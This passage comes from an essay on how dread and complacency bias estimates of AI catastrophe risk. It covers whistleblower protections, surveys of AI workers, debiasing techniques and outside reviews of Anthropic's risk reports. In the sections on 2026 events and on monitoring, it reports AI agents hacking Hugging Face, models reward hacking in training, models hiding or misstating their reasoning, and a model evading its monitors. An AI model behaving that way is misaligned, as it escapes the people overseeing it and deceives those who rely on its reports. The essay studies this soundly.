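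The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread warnings about hazards. NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust a regulator with reports of their own mistakes. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in descriptions of what went wrong. Analysts look for urgent hazards and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, send back the slip with the reporter's name on it, and put the anonymous account in a public database.

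Reporters also get some protection from punishment, which reduces their fear of the consequences. The FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they report it within ten days, the breach wasn't deliberate, and they have no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The clearest evidence that protecting people from punishment makes them report more errors comes from Denmark. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could be punished for errors they reported, and they reported about 15 in a typical year. Parliament then made reports confidential and promised not to punish the people who filed them. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year. The number of errors had surely not risen 65-fold, so the earlier count was low mainly because controllers had not been reporting their errors.

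It is harder to show that reporting prevents crashes. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, but airlines have also improved training and equipment. After the TWA crash, for example, regulators required large aircraft to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The reports are also voluntary, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

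Reports would be harder to keep anonymous at an AI company. Thousands of pilots could have misread a particular clearance, but perhaps five people have seen a particular test of an unreleased model. Pilots also usually report their own mistakes, while an AI researcher may be reporting their employer's deliberate decision.

### The law for AI insiders

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protected people who reported illegal acts and most of the risks in question weren't illegal. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

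Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, was one of those who gave their names. He had refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but that the law had offered him little protection.

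Employees of AI developers now have more protection when they report hazards, though it has large gaps. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI developers from using contracts or policies to stop employees disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee each month what they have done about the report, and inform the board every quarter. Those updates could reduce employees' sense that reporting is futile, as well as their fear.

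LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several weaknesses in these protections. Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only those responsible for managing the most serious safety incidents have protection when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. That danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who finds something strange in a model can hardly know whether it passes that threshold. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company with revenue above $500 million at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue.

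According to the timetable in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Union's general law against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. The law also covers contractors and suppliers, but the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that it protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. That excludes most staff in San Francisco. In August 2026, a bill that would protect AI employees across the United States was still awaiting a vote. Sayidali and her co-authors support the bill, partly because it would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

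### What surveys can tell us about silence

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 54% had done so more than once. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was a reason for 42%, and fear of losing shares was a reason for 40%.

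That number is less alarming than it sounds, because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. Someone who once stayed silent during an exaggerated product demonstration would count. The number is also close to findings from other industries. When Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in 2003, 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that AI workers are unusually silent.

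An earlier survey of staff at the leading AI developers found problems that have less to do with fear. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. These people would stop at the second step in the table even if they were promised they wouldn't be punished.

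People who fear the consequences of speaking publicly have some reason to. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly selected 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases in 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. But lists of famous whistleblowers leave out people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, so the risk in an ordinary report is probably much lower. The lists also leave out people who stayed silent. Many of the 30 had feared retaliation or doubted that anybody would act, but all of them spoke anyway, so we can't tell from these cases how often such feelings stop people from reporting.

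### Speaking in 2026

On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter. The hack may have made staff more afraid of the hazard, or staff may have become less afraid to speak out. The companies also had more employees by 2026.

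Signing also became safer as the list grew, since a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of its researchers for the same offence. The request was acceptable to executives too. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly called for a slower pace. The letter is good evidence that many staff were worried, but weak evidence of whether they would report a specific flaw that their employer wanted to keep quiet.

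That autumn OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most OpenAI staff probably can't either. Colleagues who believe the three will think speaking up is riskier, even if the company's account is accurate.

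In November, more than two dozen sources described the mood at Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said that models were getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that some hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

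These sources appear to have felt both kinds of fear, since they were worried enough to talk to a reporter but withheld their names. SB 53 might not have protected them, because it covers reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, not to journalists. Their anonymity also makes the story hard to assess. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and some of the sources worked elsewhere.

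AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also followed six whistleblowers who gave their names. Three later founded AI accountability organisations, and one still works for the company in question. Another won in court but can't find a job.

Some current employees speak under their own names. In September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research that AI had at least a 10% chance of leading to human extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that staff in Palisade's videos said laboratories celebrate people who build models more than those who urge caution. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic according to *The AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), gave a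 similar estimate to Nanda's when Jacob Coxon resigned.

Employees who think the danger is small had no reason to sign the July letter or call a reporter, so public statements probably make AI companies' staff look more worried than they are. But specific hazards are likely to be underreported, because describing how an unreleased model evaded its monitors could end a researcher's career, while stating a P(doom) of 10% reveals nothing confidential.

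## Ways to keep feelings from distorting an estimate

Neither the mood inside AI companies nor the number of reports from their staff shows how dangerous their systems are, so people will go on making their own estimates. They can take precautions against their feelings before, during and after making an estimate. Psychologists tested most of these precautions on other topics, such as the death penalty and world politics, and nobody seems to have tested whether any of them makes P(doom) estimates more accurate.

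### Naming the source of a mood

A bad mood that has nothing to do with AI should affect an estimate less once a person knows what caused it. This idea comes from two experiments published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore described how they ran the experiments.

In the first experiment, 61 students sat in a cramped, soundproofed room and wrote about a happy or a sad event from their lives. Schwarz and Clore told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. Sad students then rated their lives as less satisfying, but the effect was much smaller if they could blame the room for how they felt. In the second experiment, which produced the weather finding mentioned earlier, an interviewer phoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days. Students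 reported lower life satisfaction on rainy days only if the interviewer hadn't first mentioned the weather.

Larger surveys cast doubt on the weather result. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) cites one with 90,000 Australian observations and another of a million Americans, neither of which found that weather affects life satisfaction. The original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap between newly married and newly widowed people. The phone experiment had six groups of about 14 students each, so chance could easily have produced a large difference. Schwarz objected that his study was about misattributing a mood and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may still be right.

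Moods may also affect people's answers less than the 1983 experiments suggested, in which case naming a mood's source would help less. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, experimenters changed people's moods, but the participants' answers about their work, health and personality hardly changed.

Karen Gasper and Clore tried the method on risk estimates in 1998. They gave anxious people an explanation for their anxiety that was unrelated to the risks. Those who weren't usually anxious then lowered their estimates, but those who were anxious by temperament did not. A researcher who has been alarmed for ten years may be more like the second group. And if the researcher's fear is about AI itself, identifying that source is no reason to discount the fear.

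People who try to correct for a mood can correct in the wrong direction. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been sitting in a pleasant room rated their own housing as worse, presumably by comparison. It seems safer to average estimates made on several different days. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that the average of a person's two guesses at a fact was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging should partly cancel out passing moods, but lasting alarm or calm would affect every guess.

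### Rehearsing the worst

Some outcomes frighten people so much that they can't think about them. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had a friend who was trying to change careers and panicked at the thought of failing. Soares argues that such an outcome has, in effect, infinite weight in a person's decisions, because they avoid any line of thought that might lead to it. He recommends imagining the outcome in detail, without excuses or a story about how one would cope, until one can weigh it against other things.

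Soares did this at 18 with the prospect of ending up old, bitter and unsuccessful. Later, a conversation that he thought had a small chance of changing humanity's future left him jumpy, so he repeated the exercise with the end of the world. He believes it helps him think clearly when the stakes are high.

This advice comes from one person's experience, and no trial has tested it. Soares thinks that having more such conversations would eventually have had a similar effect, and his friend couldn't do the exercise at all. Therapists treat phobias by exposing people to what they fear, with good results, but phobias are out of proportion to the danger, and fear of extinction may not be.

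Picturing human extinction might also raise a person's estimate of how likely it is. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and afterward they thought the candidate they had imagined was more likely to win. Anyone who plans to try the exercise should probably write down their P(doom) first.

### Considering the opposite

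While people are judging, the main danger is the one-sided search for evidence that Kunda described. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. People found the study they agreed with more convincing and came away with stronger views. Asking them at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result helped, but asking them to be as objective as a judge made no difference.

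An AI researcher who is alarmed to read that a model deceived its testers can ask whether they would trust the same experiment if it had found the model honest. A calm researcher can likewise ask whether they would trust a reassuring experiment if its result had been alarming.

The method can backfire if people struggle to think of reasons. Schwarz and Clore explain that people judge by how easily examples come to mind, as well as by the examples themselves. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Schwarz and a colleague asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten thought the actual outcome was more inevitable than those who had to list two. Similarly, an alarmed researcher who tries to list ten reasons for calm and can't find them all might become more alarmed.

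Researchers can rely less on what comes to mind by starting from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Daniel Kahneman once asked a team writing a school curriculum to write down how long it would take, and everyone's estimate was between 18 and 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. The project took eight years. In a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, people who had about an hour's training in several techniques, including this one, made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained people did. It's unclear how much reference classes contributed to that difference.

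People disagree about the right reference class for advanced AI, which seems to be one reason the two sides of the adversarial collaboration stayed so far apart. A researcher's feelings can influence the choice of reference class before any calculation begins, so it would help to have someone else choose.

### Splitting a risk into parts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Together they give the expected damage per year. One advantage of this approach is that it is hard to feel strongly about a quantity like the number of phishing emails a criminal sends in a year.

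Splitting a risk into factors also shows where experts disagree. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one kind of attack, and they differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts, and the models predicted a lower total risk than the people did. Human fear could explain the difference, but so could a tendency in the models to underpredict large changes, and nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

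Splitting a risk into parts doesn't help if the same feeling affects every part. Suppose a researcher thinks a catastrophe requires three things: companies build AI capable of taking control, the AI has goals nobody intended, and people fail to stop it. She puts the first at 50%, the second at 40% if the first happens, and the third at 25% if the first two happen. Her estimate for all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%.

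Suppose that dread adds 0.5 to the log-odds of each step, or that complacency subtracts 0.5. Fear induced in laboratory experiments would cause a slightly larger shift, 0.6, if the effect carried over to AI researchers.

| Step | With a shift of −0.5 | What the evidence supports | With a shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that could take control | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| It has goals nobody intended | 29% | 40% | 52% |
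| People fail to stop it | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| All three | 1.8% | 5% | 11.6% |

No single step changes by more than about 12 percentage points, and each shifted figure looks reasonable by itself. But the alarmed researcher's final estimate is more than six times the complacent researcher's. If the dread had affected only the final figure, it would have raised the estimate from 5% to 8%.

For a small shift b in each step, the shift in the log-odds of the final estimate is approximately:

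b × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃)] / (1 − P)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the steps and P is their product. In the example this gives 0.5 × 1.85 / 0.95 ≈ 0.97, close to the exact value of 0.91. Steps that are nearly certain add little, so a longer argument isn't necessarily much more vulnerable. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities between 40% and 95% and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. A shift of 0.5 in each would have raised it to 13%.

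Independent errors do less damage. If three people with unrelated biases of 0.5 in either direction had each estimated one step, their errors would partly cancel, and the result would typically shift by about 0.6. Giving the steps to different people is therefore better than having one person estimate them all, provided they don't share a mood.

How a person breaks a risk into parts can also favour the answer they want. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but when people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. An alarmed person can raise an estimate by listing many ways a disaster could happen, and a calm person can lower one by listing many conditions that would have to be met first. Estimating the risk both ways and comparing the results is a useful check.

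### Writing the number down first

A group's mood can't affect an estimate that somebody wrote down before the group met. In Murray and colleagues' study, the experts gave estimates, discussed where they disagreed, and then gave estimates again.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of a border, and had them answer each one five times in a row. Students who saw each other's answers gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Discussion can still help if people have thought for themselves first. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires answer questions alone, then talk in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

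Writing estimates down privately doesn't help if everyone already shares the same feeling. If every member of a safety team has a bias of 0.5, their average has the same bias, however large the team is.

### Keeping score

Forecasters usually score themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. The penalty for a moderate bias is small, though. If the evidence supports 20% and a frightened forecaster says 30%, her expected score is 0.17 instead of 0.16, so it takes many forecasts to notice the bias.

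A researcher can learn more by checking her calibration. If she gives a 30% chance to each of 100 unrelated incidents with AI systems and 20 of them happen, she has overestimated the risk by roughly 0.54 in log-odds, and she could subtract that from the log-odds of future forecasts of the same kind. If she is just as far off about elections and sport, fear of AI is probably not the cause.

She can't assume that the same correction applies to her estimate of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

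### Deciding in advance what would count

People find it harder to explain evidence away if they have already said what it would mean. Valentine tried to do this with his review date in 2028. Medicine has some of the best evidence that this helps. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only two of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Better routine care may explain part of the fall, because it leaves less for a new treatment to improve.

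Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks a planned test has a 60% chance of catching the next model hiding its reasoning if a catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if one is not. If the test catches the model, her odds should triple from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25%. If it doesn't, her odds should halve to 1:18, or about 5%. Writing down both updated estimates before the test makes it harder to treat a bad result as decisive and a good one as meaningless. She can also check that these estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average out to her current 10%, as in Carlsmith's argument about predictable updates (0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% ≈ 10%).

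But people can usually change the commitments they make. AI companies set thresholds for how capable a model can become before they take further precautions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over a larger change. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. There can be good reasons to revise a commitment, but a company that wants to carry on will find those reasons more convincing than it should.

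It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give an early warning.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Outsiders can look for errors that the people who made an estimate have reasons to overlook. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, having called it "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument had eight main claims, several with a likelihood attached, such as that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. Slight overconfidence in each claim could therefore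 compound, as in the example with three steps.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

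Both organisations said the risk was low, but their different reasons matter more than the shared conclusion. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, it will rise as they improve, whereas good safeguards may keep it low for longer. The review doesn't establish whether hope or self-interest had made Anthropic too confident, since haste or unclear evidence could also lead to a poorly supported argument.

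Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. In November, Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To avoid helping other AI developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

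In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. Moods also spread between people who spend time together, so reviewers could pick up the alarm or calm of the people they review. But these ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

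### What a person might lose by feeling less

A researcher who learns to distrust every uneasy feeling may ignore a useful warning. Roger Boisjoly's fear for the space shuttle came from years of work on its boosters, and he was right. In 2007 Myeong-Gu Seo and Lisa Feldman Barrett followed 101 investors who traded in a stock-market simulation for 20 working days and reported their feelings while trading. Investors with more intense feelings made better decisions on average. So did those who were better at telling their feelings apart, apparently because they could keep those feelings from biasing their choices. Strong feelings may be less useful to people estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, who don't get the quick feedback that share prices give investors.

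Fear can also keep people working. If a researcher stays on a difficult safety project out of dread, becoming calmer might improve their estimate but also end the project.

Most of the methods avoid this drawback because they don't try to calm anyone. But rehearsing the worst and the reappraisal that volunteers practised in Heilman's experiments are both meant to reduce fear. A person who names the source of a bad mood may still feel bad, but has less reason to treat the mood as evidence about AI. Considering the opposite, using reference classes, splitting a risk, writing estimates down first, keeping score, making commitments and asking for outside review can all work without reducing the fear.

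A person who doesn't set a feeling aside still has to decide how much it should affect the estimate. If a researcher dreads AI because of an experiment her estimate already includes, raising the estimate because of the dread would count the experiment twice. But an engineer who feels uneasy about a model and can't say why may have noticed something that nobody has included in an estimate yet. That feeling is a good reason to look at the model again, and to tell a colleague if the company doesn't punish people for raising false alarms.
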